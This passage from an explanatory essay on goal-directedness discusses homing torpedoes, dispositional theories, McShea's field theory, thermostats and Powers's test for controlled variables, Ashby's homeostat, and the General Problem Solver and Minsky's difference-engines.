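Tugby treats both as part of a wider problem of failure, which is how to distinguish a system directed at a goal it never reaches from a system that isn't directed at anything. The philosopher Lowell Nissen called the older theories "trial and success" theories, because they identify a system's goal from occasions when systems like it succeeded. This approach works for a torpedo that misses if others of the same model have hit ships, but not if every torpedo of that model has *k* set to 2.5 and none has ever hit anything.

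The designers' intentions can't settle the matter, because these theories try to explain purpose without presupposing it. A stored description of the target, like the one in the General Problem Solver, might settle it, but this torpedo has none. Tugby finds it hard to see how simple goal-directed systems could literally contain representations.

### What the torpedo would do if there were a ship

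We might instead say that the circling torpedo is directed at ships because, if a ship came within range, the torpedo would steer toward it, correct for disturbances and hit it. Tugby agrees that this is probably the best chance of explaining goals in terms of behaviour. But it faces the same problems philosophers met when they tried to define dispositions, such as being fragile or soluble, by what would happen under certain conditions.

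Sometimes the test itself removes the disposition. The philosopher C. B. Martin imagined a live wire connected to a device that cuts the power the instant a conductor touches the wire. The wire is live, but no current would flow if a conductor touched it. Philosophers call such a device a "fink". In Tugby's version, the cat's owner would offer it salmon the moment a mouse appeared, and the cat would lose interest in the mouse. Until then, the cat was still waiting for a mouse. A torpedo would be similar if a faulty switch turned off its homing system whenever it picked up an engine.

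The philosopher David Lewis tried to exclude finks by adding the condition that the object keeps the relevant internal properties for long enough. We would then ask what the cat would do if a mouse appeared and the cat stayed interested in mice. But something outside the object can still prevent the result without changing the object. A pile of uranium above a certain mass is disposed to undergo a chain reaction, and boron rods stop it by absorbing radiation. A steel net around a harbour likewise stops a torpedo. Lewis's condition also doesn't help when *k* is 2.5, because that torpedo keeps all its internal properties and still misses.

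The opposite problem is that the expected result may occur without the disposition. Lewis's example is a styrofoam dish that isn't fragile. If someone struck it, the noise would annoy a person nearby so much that they would tear it apart, so the dish would break if struck. Tugby compares this with a bird of prey that always strikes slightly off target. It would wound its prey in any circumstances, but it is trying to kill. Scheffler's bowl of cream raises the same problem. A cat crouching at a mousehole would go after cream if any appeared, but it isn't crouching there to get cream.

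Tugby objects to saying that the system would reach its goal unless some obstacle prevented it, because we would then have to say what counts as an obstacle. We can't list every possible obstacle, because there may be infinitely many. If we define an obstacle as anything that would prevent the goal, we are saying only that the torpedo would hit a ship unless something stopped it, which is also true of a brick.

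These examples make an exact definition look unlikely, but they don't make the question useless. A captain who wants to protect a ship still needs to know what the torpedo would do near a buoy that plays engine noise. The counterexamples also depend on our already knowing the goal. We are told that the cat wants a mouse and the bird wants to kill, and we accept this easily because cats and birds plausibly have wants. It is much less clear that there is a fact about whether the torpedo is after ships or engine noise, beyond what it would do when it meets each.

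Tugby suggests that there could be such a fact. Some philosophers treat dispositions as real features of things, which they call powers, rather than defining them by what would happen. On this view, a glass is fragile even if nothing ever strikes it, and its fragility is why it would break if struck. Tugby explores the idea that goal-directedness is also a power, one that belongs to complex systems and shows itself in plastic and persistent behaviour. On this account, what the system would do depends on the power, which can't be reduced to a list of those behaviours.

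This view accounts for failure because a power is directed at a certain result whether or not the result ever occurs. A torpedo that circles in silence until it sinks can still have been directed at hitting ships. Philosophers disagree about what this directedness is. Some compare it to the way a thought can be about something that doesn't exist. Others take it to be a relation between properties, or a basic state of being directed at an end. Tugby doesn't choose between these accounts here, and presents the approach as worth pursuing rather than as proved by the failure of the definitions.

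It also has problems that Tugby acknowledges. If a power needs only a little plasticity and persistence to count as goal-directed, most or even all powers might qualify. And people seem to pursue impossible goals, but it isn't clear how a system could have a power to do something impossible. Another worry is that the view doesn't help us find out what a torpedo's goal is. If one torpedo has a power to hit ships and another has a power to reach engine noise, we would still have to test them with ships and buoys to tell them apart.

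### The torpedo in a field of sound

Daniel McShea, a biologist and philosopher, looks for the source of direction outside the system. In *Recent Research*, he explains that every goal-directed system consists of a small thing inside a larger "field" that guides it. The torpedo is the small thing, and the field is the sound spreading out from the ship.

Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept*, use this to explain plasticity and persistence. A sea turtle can find its way back to the beach where it hatched from many places in the ocean, and can recover if it drifts off course, because the Earth's magnetic field guides it wherever it goes. Likewise, the torpedo can start from any side of the ship and recover if a current pushes it off course, as long as it stays within range of the sound. The turtle's brain and the torpedo's microphones and rudder are necessary,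 but on this theory "it is always and only the field that directs".

Their evidence includes an experiment on dung beetles. A beetle that has made a ball of dung has to get it away from the pile before other beetles steal it, and at night it uses the Milky Way to keep to a straight line. When researchers put small shields on the beetles' heads to block their view of the sky, the beetles became disoriented. Babcock and McShea argue that if we looked only at the beetle's nerves and muscles, we would leave out what was guiding it.

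The field account explains some failures well. The torpedo with *k* at 2.5 is in the same field as the torpedo with *k* at 0.5, so we can say what both are directed at and attribute the miss to the steering. If the sound comes from a buoy, the torpedo is directed at the buoy, whatever the people who launched it had in mind. Because fields can be solid, the account also counts the marble in a bowl as goal-directed to a minimal degree.

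But suppose an engineer swaps the wires from the two microphones, so that the torpedo turns away from the sound. It now avoids ships plastically and persistently, in the same field. Babcock and McShea allow that a field isn't enough to make something goal-directed, and they could say that the field gives the ship's position while the wiring determines how the torpedo responds to it. But then the wiring makes the difference between seeking ships and avoiding them, and it is hard to maintain that only the field directs the torpedo. There is a similar doubt about the beetles, because the Milky Way helps them go straight but contains no information about where the dung pile is.

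The account is harder to defend when the field disappears. *Field goals* (2022) describes a sunflower whose head follows the sun and would stop moving without the sun's rays because it would have no direction. Similarly, if the ship stops its engines, a simple torpedo loses its error signal and keeps going the way it was headed. But an engineer could easily add a circuit that makes the torpedo circle when it loses the sound and resume the chase when the sound returns. The circling looks at least as goal-directed as the chase, even though no sound from the ship is guiding it.

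McShea could look for another field inside the torpedo, and the search circuit could be one that directs the rudder. Field theorists say that a field has to be outside the thing it guides, but it can be inside the same organism or machine. McShea speculates that in people a larger field directs thoughts and behaviour, and *Machine wanting* (2013) suggests that this field is neural. The same paper allows that in a computer the smaller thing might be only virtually inside the larger one, though it gives reasons to think that physical containment works better. *Agency as Internal Control* (Babcock and McShea, 2024) distinguishes being goal-directed from being self-directed, and makes a system's degree of agency depend on how many fields it contains and how deeply they are nested.

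That would save the theory, but "field" would now cover sound, a lake's sloping bank, a want and wiring. Babcock and McShea accept that the concept is permissive, but reply that "mechanism" is too, and just as much so. A John Templeton Foundation grant description, *Purpose, Agency, and Field Theory*, acknowledges that the theory needs more work on what counts as a directing field and how it directs the things inside it. The ordinary engineering description of the searching torpedo is already quite informative. A circuit stays in one state while there is sound and switches to another when the sound stops. The simpler torpedo has no such circuit, so once the ship is silent, the torpedo's internal state is the same whether it has lost its target or is pointed straight at it.

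## The thermostat and Ashby's homeostat, which hold a variable steady

When someone turns a thermostat's dial to 20 degrees, the setting stands for the condition the machine should bring about. The simple torpedo has no part that stands for hitting a ship. A thermostat also keeps the temperature near the chosen value for as long as it has power, whereas a torpedo is finished when it hits a hull.

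### Inside the thermostat

An old-fashioned room thermostat contains a strip of two metals, which serves as its sensor. One metal expands more than the other as it warms, so the strip bends by an amount that depends on its temperature. Turning the dial moves an electrical contact nearer to the strip or further from it, and the position of the contact is the set value. No separate part compares the temperature with the set value, because the gap between strip and contact depends on both. When the strip is cold enough, it touches the contact, closes a circuit and switches on the heating.

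John McCarthy's *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) describes a thermostat that turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the setting, turns it off a degree above, and changes nothing in between. With the dial at 20, the heating is on in a room at exactly 20 if the room is warming up from 19, and off if it is cooling down from 21. This is negative feedback, like the torpedo's steering, except that the correction is all or nothing.

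The position of the contact stands for the goal. It is set before the room reaches 20 degrees, and it stays the same even if the boiler breaks and the room never gets that warm. It represents the goal only in a very thin sense, since nothing about it refers to rooms or comfort. The numbers on the dial are for the user, and the thermostat would work equally well without them. The torpedo also has a set value, a difference of zero between its microphones, but the wiring fixes that value, so nobody can adjust it.

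William Powers, who applied control theory to psychology, calls the set value a reference signal. In *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, Powers (1978) points out that users set this signal in machines, whereas internal processes set it in organisms. Powers also calls the internal kind a purpose. He thought psychologists had overlooked it partly because a well-known diagram by Wiener labelled the reference signal "input", which they took to mean a stimulus to the senses. In a thermostat, the position of one small contact is both the user's instruction and the stored description of the goal.

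### Powers's test

A controlled variable is a quantity that a system keeps near a set value by opposing whatever disturbs it. Powers's test for finding one has four steps:

1. Pick a quantity that the system might be controlling.
2. Work out how much a disturbance would change it if nothing opposed the change.
3. Apply the disturbance. If the quantity changes about as much as predicted, the system isn't controlling it. If it changes much less, something is cancelling the disturbance.
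4. Stop the system from sensing the quantity, and see whether the control disappears.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a room loses 100 watts of heat for every degree it is warmer than the street. The street is at 5 degrees and the thermostat is set to 20, so the heating has to supply 1,500 watts on average. Someone then opens a window, which doubles the loss to 200 watts per degree. If the heating still supplied 1,500 watts, the room would cool to 12.5 degrees, which is 7.5 degrees warmer than the street. But the thermostat keeps the heating on for longer, and the room averages 19.8 degrees. The room has cooled by 0.2 degrees instead of 7.5, so the system has cancelled about 97% of the disturbance.

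The thermostat can hold the room at 20°C only within limits. Suppose the heating's full power is 4,000 watts. If the street cools to −5°C with the window still open, the room needs 5,000 watts to stay at 20°C, so the heating runs all the time and the room settles at 15°C.

In the second case, also with invented numbers, the window is closed, the street is back at 5 degrees, and a small lamp sits just below the thermostat. The lamp keeps the metal strip 6 degrees warmer than the air in the room but hardly warms the room. Without any control, the strip would rise to 26 degrees and the room would stay at 20. Instead, the heating stays off until the strip has cooled to its usual range, and by then the room is down to 14.

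| Disturbance | Quantity | Change expected without control | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open window | Strip temperature | −7.5 | −0.2 |
| Open window | Room temperature | −7.5 | −0.2 |
| Lamp | Strip temperature | +6 | 0 |
| Lamp | Room temperature | 0 | −6 |

Placing a lamp next to a thermostat shows that the thermostat controls the temperature of its sensing strip rather than that of the room. The lamp warms the strip, so the thermostat turns off the heating and the room gets cold, although the lamp alone would have left the room as it was. Opening a window can't show which temperature the thermostat controls, because it cools the strip and the room equally.

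McCarthy's *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* (1983) quotes the instructions for an electric blanket, which warn against putting the control on a radiator because the control would "think" the whole room was hot and turn the blanket down, leaving the bed too cold.

Powers's general point is that "control systems control what they sense". To make such a system useful, a designer has to make the sensed quantity depend on what the user cares about and shield it from other influences. The torpedo controls the difference between its two microphone signals, so a buoy playing engine noise can fool it.

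The test also works on people. In one of Powers's experiments, four bars of light moved up and down on a screen, and a computer disturbed each bar with a separate random signal. A handle moved all four bars at once, two in one direction and two in the other. Powers asked people to choose one bar and hold it steady. An observer couldn't tell which bar they had chosen by watching the handle, since it moved all four. Powers therefore calculated how much each bar would vary if the handle's movements were unrelated to the random signals, and compared this with how much it actually varied. Only the chosen bar varied far less than predicted. When Powers covered that bar with a strip of card, people could no longer hold it steady, but covering the other bars made no difference.

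We can calculate how much of a disturbance should get through. Suppose that, for every unit by which the quantity departs from its set value, the system pushes it back by *G* units. A disturbance that would have moved the quantity by *d* then moves it by only *e*, where

*e* = *d* − *Ge*, so *e* = *d* / (1 + *G*)

Powers estimated that *G* was at least 30 for most practised people, so about 3% of the disturbance or less went uncorrected. An on-off thermostat has no single value of *G*, but the idea is the same.

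When a system controls a variable well, its actions barely correlate with that variable, so an investigator who relied on correlations would dismiss the variable as a cause of the system's behaviour. The correlation between the handle and the bar that people were controlling was usually below 0.1, while the correlation between the handle and the random signal was usually above 0.99, even though people could detect the signal only through its effect on the bar. Similarly, a well-heated house's daily fuel use follows the weather closely and the indoor temperature hardly at all, although the thermostat senses only the indoor temperature.

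The test depends on someone thinking of the right quantity to try. In another experiment, people kept two bars level while both drifted up and down, or kept three bars in a straight line. Powers counted sixteen features of the display that a person could hold steady with the one handle. An experimenter who measured only the position of each bar could easily miss that the person was controlling anything. In the foreword to *Living Control Systems* (1989), a collection of Powers's papers, Richard Marken makes finding the controlled variables the main task of a new kind of psychology, because behaviour has many results and only some of them are controlled.

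The marble in the bowl can't pass the last step of the test because it has no sensor to cover. This is a better reason to exclude it than the number of forces acting on it, but it won't satisfy Bedau, who would still ask what the control is good for.

### Ashby's homeostat

Suppose an electrician wires a thermostat backwards, so that the heating comes on when the room is too warm. The room gets hotter, so the heating stays on, and the thermostat cannot correct the mistake.

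W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist, built a machine that could recover from this kind of fault. In *Design for a Brain* (1952), he wanted to explain how a purely mechanical nervous system could learn, and why learning usually changes behaviour for the better. A kitten that meets a fire for the first time may spit at it, stalk it or walk almost into it, but later learns to sit where it is neither too hot nor too cold. On Ashby's account, the kitten has to keep certain essential variables within limits. *Fungal Memory and Minimal Cognition* (2026) gives temperature, pressure and pulse rate as examples.

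Ashby's homeostat had four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. The angles of the magnets represented the essential variables. Each unit sent out a current proportional to how far its magnet had turned from the centre, and the currents from the other three units pushed its magnet one way or the other. Adjustable components set the direction and strength of each push. With some settings, the magnets moved to the centre and returned there if someone displaced them, but with others they pushed one another further and further out.

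Up to this point the homeostat is an elaborate thermostat. Ashby then added a switch with 25 positions to each unit. Each position gave some of the connections different values, which Ashby took from a published table of random numbers. If a unit's magnet swung about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay closed and the unit's switch began stepping from one position to the next. The switch stopped when the magnet came back within the limit. The four switches together allow 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations.

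Ashby first tried a single unit whose output fed back into itself. When he reversed the connection, the magnet moved away from the centre until it passed the limit, and the first new setting happened to bring it back. He then reversed the connection again, and this time three settings failed before a fourth worked.

Ashby connected two units and reversed the effect of unit 1 on unit 2. The magnets moved further and further from their central positions until the switch reversed the effect of unit 2 on unit 1, so that the two reversals cancelled out.

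In another test, Ashby joined two of the magnets with a light glass fibre so that they had to move together. He thought of this complication only after building the machine. The fibre made the system unstable, the switches stepped, and the magnets settled again. When Ashby removed the fibre, the system became unstable once more, because the new connections worked only with the fibre in place.

Ashby called such a system ultrastable. *Associative Memory for Non-Stationary Environments* (2025) describes it as two loops, a fast one that makes ordinary corrections and a slower one that changes the system's structure only when the fast loop fails to keep an essential variable within bounds. When someone opens a window, a thermostat changes how long the heating stays on but keeps the same rule for switching it, whereas the homeostat can change its rule. Ashby compares the homeostat with an aircraft's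 autopilot. If someone connects the ailerons backwards, the autopilot makes every roll worse until the plane is lost. A homeostat would also make the roll worse at first, but only until the roll passed a limit and the switches began to step.

No part of the homeostat represents the connections it will end up with, or ranks one set of connections above another. It steps through settings in an order that doesn't depend on what went wrong, and stops at the first one that keeps the magnets within their limits.

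Ashby saw a similar process in *Stentor*, a single-celled pond animal. The biologist H. S. Jennings had directed a cloud of carmine grains at one. It bent aside, then briefly reversed the current of water it draws toward its mouth, then contracted into its tube, and finally broke loose and swam away. Each new reaction came after the earlier ones had failed to end the irritation. But the reactions usually came in much the same order, and all of them were plausible ways to escape the grains, so *Stentor*'s search was less blind than the homeostat's.

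### What blind resetting costs

The homeostat keeps no record of which settings worked. When Ashby reversed the single unit's connection for the second time, he restored the original wiring, so the original setting would have worked again, but the switch stepped forward through three settings that failed. *Mortal Computation* (2023) describes a later version with a memory, in which past successes influenced the choice of settings and the machine became stable sooner.

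Adding units makes the search much longer. Ten units with 25 positions each would have about 95 trillion combinations. The search could still be short if most of them worked, but in large systems most don't. *Component response rate variation underlies the stability of highly complex finite systems* (2018) reports how many of 100,000 randomly wired systems of each size were stable: 99,974 with two components, 61,759 with ten, and 3,032 with eighteen. If each reset produced a new system of this kind, a machine with eighteen components would need about 33 tries on average. These systems are mathematical models, not homeostats, and the exact numbers depend on how strongly the components affect one another. But the decline gets steeper as the systems grow, and going from seventeen components to eighteen nearly halves the number that are stable.

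The difficulty is that all the units need good settings at once. Someone who throws twenty coins together, and picks them all up again after any tail, will need about a million throws to get twenty heads, but only about six if they leave the heads on the table and rethrow the tails. In a homeostat whose units all affect one another, a unit can lose a good setting because a bad setting elsewhere may push its magnet over the limit. Ashby says in the preface that ultrastability is inadequate unless the system also has "part-functions", variables that stay constant for some of the time. These would allow some parts to keep still while others change.

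Every failed try also takes place in the real world, so the limits that trigger a reset have to be well inside the limits of survival. An aircraft that tries out connections at random, for example, needs enough height to survive its failed tries.

In return, the designer has much less to specify. Ashby estimated that the builder of an ordinary linear system with a thousand variables has to set at least a thousand quantities correctly to make it stable. An ultrastable system of the same size needs about six specifications and can find the rest by itself, given enough time.

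### Whether a thermostat believes anything

We have described both machines without saying that they believe or want anything. McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", thought we could say that even a thermostat believes and wants things. He ascribes to it three possible beliefs (that the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribes no other beliefs to it, not even about whether the heating is on. The philosopher John Searle, in a passage that Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reprints, calls McCarthy's claim his all-time favourite among exaggerated claims for the computer.

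McCarthy admitted that the example was partly a provocation, and that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to a simple thermostat to understand it. He argued that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person. Doing so can help with repairs. When the upstairs of McCarthy's house got too hot, one possibility was that the upstairs thermostat wrongly "believed" it was cold there, and another was that the furnace thermostat wrongly "believed" the water was too cold. The actual cause was a stuck valve. A controller had "tried" to shut off the hot water and "couldn't". McCarthy also pointed out that the same three beliefs fit all thermostats, even though they measure temperature in different ways.

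A plumber would learn just as much from hearing that the controller had sent the signal and the valve hadn't moved. Dennett, though he too is willing to ascribe beliefs to the thermostat, also shows a problem with saying that its belief is about the room. The same mechanism could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train if someone connected it to different equipment. Nothing inside it is specifically about heat. At most, it believes that some unspecified thing has too much or too little of some unspecified quality.

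Dennett imagines improving the thermostat's connections to the world. We give it an eye that can see people shivering, an ear so that they can tell it they are cold, and enough geography to work out that a house in Winnipeg in December is probably cold. It also chooses its own fuel, buys from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping. Each addition makes it harder to use the machine for anything except heating a building. Eventually its internal states make sense only as beliefs about heat and this particular room, and Dennett would then say that it has those beliefs.

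An ordinary thermostat can't distinguish a warm room from a strip warmed by a lamp, because the strip is its only sensor. With the additions, it could detect that everyone in the room is wearing a coat even though the strip reads 20 degrees. If it then turned up the heating, it would pass Powers's test for controlling something much closer to the warmth of the room.

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett agrees with much of this but thinks Dennett shouldn't have started with the thermostat. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett (1993) proposes a "unity condition", which says we should explain behaviour by beliefs and wants only when they unite events that otherwise have little in common. An animal looking for food may dig, climb or chase, in response to a smell, a sound or a movement. In each case, it does something likely to get it food. But if an animal just waves its tentacles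 whenever it detects a certain chemical, that one rule covers all its behaviour, and saying that it wants food adds nothing. A thermostat is like this second animal, since it closes a switch whenever its strip cools to a certain point.

This seems right about the simple thermostat, and it also answers McCarthy's point about the variety of thermostats, since "it turns the heating on below the setting" applies to all of them without mentioning beliefs. The homeostat is a harder case because it ended up with different connections after Ashby reversed a wire than after he tied two magnets together, yet both sets of connections bring the magnets back. But one rule, that a switch steps whenever its magnet is past 45 degrees, covers every change it made, so by Bennett's condition it probably doesn't want anything either. Dennett's improved thermostat would meet the condition. Bennett accepts that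 the condition is a matter of degree, but says that some things don't meet it at all.

### Whether goals are real or projected

Dennett and Bennett both think that facts about behaviour can make such descriptions right or wrong. Okasha, as we saw with the marble, takes seriously the possibility that we only project goals onto things, and gives three reasons. People readily see purposes that aren't there. Biologists in general seldom use the term "goal-directed", though they use "function" all the time. And the processes that philosophers call goal-directed are so different that knowing how a salamander regrows a leg doesn't help us understand how a salmon finds its stream.

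Okasha's alternative to projection was an inner state that represents the goal. The system could, for example, compare this inner state with its actual state and then change the actual state to match. Okasha is discussing organisms, but the description very nearly fits a thermostat.

The best reply to the idea that we project goals onto machines is that some of the facts don't depend on our inclinations. Most people who look at a thermostat would say that it keeps the room at 20 degrees, and the lamp example shows that they would be wrong. If we were only projecting, it is hard to see what we could be wrong about. Whether a prediction from the intentional stance comes true isn't up to us either. Dennett contrasts useful predictions with saying that a lectern wants to stay where it is. That prediction succeeds, but only because we already knew that the lectern wouldn't move and chose a desire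 to fit. We can use a thermostat's set value, however, to predict what the heating will do on a future cold night.

A category can be real even if its members work by different mechanisms. Dennett points out that many different devices could serve as a spark plug, and someone who didn't realise this wouldn't understand engines. Similarly, a kidney and a thermostat can both control something, even though they work differently.

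Someone who thinks we project goals onto machines can accept all of this. They can say that the thermostat controls the temperature of its strip, and that calling this a goal only adds a comparison with people. We might reply with Okasha's inner representation, but only if we can say what the position of the contact represents. If it represents a temperature for the strip, the thermostat is working perfectly while the lamp is on. If it represents a temperature for the room, the thermostat has been failing ever since someone put the lamp there. The strip, the contact and the switch fit both answers equally well, and we usually choose the room because people buy thermostats to keep rooms warm.

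## The General Problem Solver, which holds a description of the wanted state

The position of a thermostat's contact can represent only a warmer or cooler room. In 1957, Allen Newell, Clifford Shaw and Herbert Simon developed the General Problem Solver (GPS), a program that could store a much fuller description of what it was supposed to bring about, such as a whole formula in logic. Minsky's difference-engine is a simplified version of GPS, which he thought was the first machine to behave clearly as though it had a goal.

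*Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (Newell and Simon, 1958) is an early account of the General Problem Solver. *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2* (Newell, 1963) describes a later version in enough detail for us to follow the program from one goal to the next.

The core of the program contained no facts about logic or any other subject. It worked with objects, differences between objects, and operators, which are the permitted ways of turning one object into another. For each type of problem, a programmer added its objects and operators, a ranking of the differences, and a table that linked each difference to the operators likely to reduce it. The 1963 version could work on two types of problem, proofs in logic and a puzzle about crossing a river.

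### Three kinds of goal

In GPS, a goal is a record in the computer's memory. It describes what the program should achieve, lists the methods available, and keeps a history of earlier attempts. There are three kinds:

- *Transform object A into object B.* The program compares A with B, part by part. If they match, it has succeeded. If not, it creates a goal of reducing the difference it has found, and then a goal of transforming the result into B.
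- *Reduce a difference between A and B.* The program looks up the difference in the table and picks an operator that it hasn't already tried and that passes a quick check of whether it fits. It then creates a goal of applying that operator to A.
- *Apply an operator to A.* The program compares A with the form that the operator requires. If A fits, the operator produces a new object. If A doesn't fit, the operator is blocked, and the program creates a subgoal of reducing whatever difference is blocking it.

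In this strategy, called means-ends analysis, the program chooses a means by looking at how the present situation differs from the end. Its search is much less blind than the homeostat's. In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Minsky dismissed Ashby's ultrastability as hardly more than searching until something stops the search.

Ranking the differences helps the program avoid subgoals that are harder than the problem they are meant to solve. Before working on a new difference, the program compares it with one it has already taken on, and it can reject the subgoal if the new difference isn't smaller. Newell and Simon also found that it was usually best to remove the most important difference first, because removing it tends to change several others.

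GPS also kept better records than the homeostat. It could return to a goal any number of times, and each time it took account of what it had already tried and did something different. It stopped when it found no remaining difference, ran out of things to try, or reached a limit on the number of steps or the depth of subgoals. Because of these records, a goal needed 100 to 150 words of computer memory, compared with about 30 for a formula in logic.

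### A short problem in logic

Newell follows the program through a problem that takes ten goals. In English, the starting formula is "R, and if not P then Q", and the program has to turn it into "Q or P, and R".

Goal 1 is to transform the starting formula into the target. The program compares them and finds that R is on the left when it should be on the right. Goal 2 is to reduce that difference. In the table, the program finds a rule for swapping two parts of a formula. It rejects the version for "or" because the formula's main connective is "and", and accepts the version for "and". Goal 3 is to apply that version. That works, so goal 4 is to transform the new formula into the target, and the program repeats the process.

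| Goals | Difference | Rule | New formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | R is on the wrong side | "A and B" becomes "B and A" | (if not P then Q) and R |
| 4–6 | The left part has "if … then" instead of "or" | "If A then B" becomes "not A, or B" | (P or Q) and R |
| 7–9 | P and Q are in the wrong order | "A or B" becomes "B or A" | (Q or P) and R |
| 10 | None | None | |

The second rule strictly gives "not not P, or Q", but the program removes double negatives without creating a goal for them. At goal 5, it compares the wrong connective with the difference it dealt with at goal 2. The wrong connective counts as the smaller difference because it affects only one part of the formula, so the program goes ahead. When goal 10 succeeds, so does goal 7, which depended on it, then goal 4, and then goal 1.

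Every operator in this run worked the first time, so the program never had to deal with a blocked one.

### Six people, one boat and a growing difference

In the river puzzle, three missionaries and three cannibals want to cross a river in a boat that holds two people and needs at least one to row. Cannibals who outnumber the missionaries on either bank will eat them.

We can apply GPS's method to this by hand. Suppose the table lists two differences, people on the wrong bank and the boat on the wrong bank, and ranks the boat as the smaller one. Two cannibals row over first. That leaves four people on the starting bank and the boat on the far side, so the goals build up like this:

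1. Transform the present arrangement into one with everyone on the far bank.
2. Reduce the number of people on the starting bank.
3. Apply the operator "row two people across". This is blocked, because the boat is on the far bank.
4. Reduce the difference in the boat's position.
5. Apply the operator "row back".

One cannibal rows back. This unblocks the operator at step 3, so two more people can cross. The shortest solution takes eleven crossings, and the number of people on the starting bank goes 6, 4, 5, 3, 4, 2, 4, 2, 3, 1, 2, 0.

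People find the sixth crossing the hardest to accept. One missionary and one cannibal are still on the starting bank, and everyone else is across. If one person rows back alone, a missionary will be outnumbered on one of the banks. Two cannibals can't go back either, and two missionaries would only undo the previous crossing. So a missionary and a cannibal have to return together, and the number left to cross goes from two back up to four.

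A machine that rejected every move that increased the number of people on the starting bank would get stuck after the first crossing. GPS avoids this because it isn't trying to reduce that number while it is working on the boat's position. It allows the increase without predicting that it will help later. This is enough for this puzzle, which rarely has more than one safe move that leads to a new arrangement.

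Other problems do offer a choice, and the method can go wrong on them. In *Intentions and Goals*, Minsky calls it a "severe limitation" that a difference-engine by itself can't plan several steps ahead, and so can't accept a short-term loss for a larger gain later. His example is a child called Carol, who is building an arch and puts a block where it prevents her from building the rest. C2 Wiki's *General Problem Solver* mentions a well-known problem of this kind, the Sussman anomaly. Block C is on top of block A, and block B is beside them. We want A on B and B on C, but we have to undo whichever subgoal we complete first. If we put A on B first, we have to take A off again to get B onto C. If we put B on C first, A is at the bottom of the pile, and we have to take the pile apart to reach it.

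Look-ahead search solves this by trying sequences of moves in a model of the problem and judging each sequence by where it ends. It soon finds the sequence of moving C to the table, putting B on C, and putting A on B. A search can also accept the sixth crossing of the river because it leads to the eleventh. McCarthy's *Notes on the Missionaries and Cannibals* (1978) points out that the river puzzle has only 32 possible states, including those in which cannibals eat missionaries, so the simplest search program can solve it quickly.

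Most interesting problems are far too big to search in full. Minsky put the number of move choices in a full search at about 10⁴⁰ for checkers and 10¹²⁰ for chess. A program therefore needs a way to decide which sequences are worth trying, and one obvious guide is the set of differences between the present state and the goal. But these differences are a poor guide when most small changes don't affect how close the program is to the goal and a few affect it enormously. Minsky thought this was common in difficult problems, and usually a more basic obstacle than getting stuck at a false peak.

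Newell and Simon moved on to other methods, partly, Minsky suspected, because of the short-term loss problem. Minsky thought they should have kept going.

### The difference-engine as a theory of having a goal

If we define a goal as something one wants to achieve, we have to say what wanting is, and we end up with words like "desire", "purpose" and "aim", which are no clearer. Minsky tried to get out of this circle by describing a machine instead. According to *Difference-Engines*, it needs:

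- a description of a wanted situation
- subagents, or smaller processes, that become active in response to particular differences between the wanted situation and the actual one
- a tendency in each subagent to reduce the difference that activated it.

A subagent presumably stays active as long as its difference remains, so the machine keeps trying and needs no separate part for persistence. *Intentions and Goals* lists persistence separately, along with aim and resourcefulness. Aim is the description of the wanted state, together with the ability to recognise how the present situation differs from it. Resourcefulness is having methods that may reduce those differences, and persistence is continuing to apply them. Having an active goal means running a process with these three features.

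A thermostat meets the earlier list quite well, since its contact serves as a description of the wanted temperature and a cold strip activates a switch that reduces the difference. It meets the later list slightly less well, because it has only one remedy and so isn't very resourceful. Minsky's example of resourcefulness in temperature control is a baby, who can sweat, pant or stretch out when hot, and shiver or curl up when cold.

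The theory also explains where subgoals come from, because each difference the machine has to reduce becomes one. Minsky imagines Joan, who is in Boston and has to present a proposal in New York the next day. The meeting is 200 miles away, the presentation isn't finished, and she has to pay for the journey. She plans to fly and works out how to get to the airport. But parking and security would waste a lot of time, whereas the train takes four hours, lets her work, and stops near the meeting. She drops the flight and all its subgoals but keeps the goal of being in New York. A machine that stored only the instruction "go to the airport" would have no basis for switching to the train.

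Minsky acknowledges that this account of goals leaves out the joy of success and the misery of failure. He thinks such feelings come from the interaction of many processes involved in pursuing a goal, and aren't part of the goal itself.

### Why Builder's persistence is not enough

Minsky's block-stacking program Builder persists in rebuilding its tower but has no description of a tower. *Intentions* explains that Builder only keeps finding blocks and putting them on top of other blocks.

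Builder and a difference-engine would both rebuild a tower we knocked down, but they would act differently if we gave each a finished tower of three blocks and left some spare blocks on the floor. If Builder works as Minsky describes, it will put the spare blocks on top. A difference-engine with a description of a three-block tower will find no difference between the tower and its description, so it will do nothing. If we changed the description to a tower of five blocks, it would add two more. Builder has no description to change, so we would have to rewrite its program.

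This is a reasonable argument that the two machines are different, but it is less clear that only one of them has a goal. The homeostat kept its magnets near the centre without representing the connections that would keep them there, and Heylighen's attractors need no representation at all. If having a goal means reliably reaching an end despite disturbances, a description of the wanted state isn't necessary. A description matters more if having a goal also means being able to stop at the right point, change direction when someone changes the target, and choose a new route to the same end.

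Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, add that goals can be combined with one another and with new knowledge. Someone who wants to run a marathon and avoid injury will still train, but will lengthen the runs gradually, and will start to stretch if they learn that stretching prevents injuries. Behaviours are much harder to combine directly. Abel and Ho imagine a rat that knows one path to a big cheese and a small blue one, and another to the big cheese and a small pink one. If we average the two paths, the rat may walk straight to the big cheese and miss both small ones. To collect all three, it has to combine the goals first and then work out a path.

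Minsky's requirement also depends on how much description is enough. An imaginary student in *Intentions and Goals* asks whether a list of desired properties would do instead of a representation of the whole situation. Minsky replies that it is a matter of degree, since nobody could specify every aspect of a situation, and that even a single property can be enough. But if a single property is enough, the position of a thermostat's contact counts as a description, and the requirement rules out little besides Builder and the marble. The requirement may also be a problem in the baby's case, because Minsky counts temperature control as one of our goals and says we don't recognise it as one because we can't observe it in ourselves. By Minsky's own standard, something in the baby would have to describe the right temperature.

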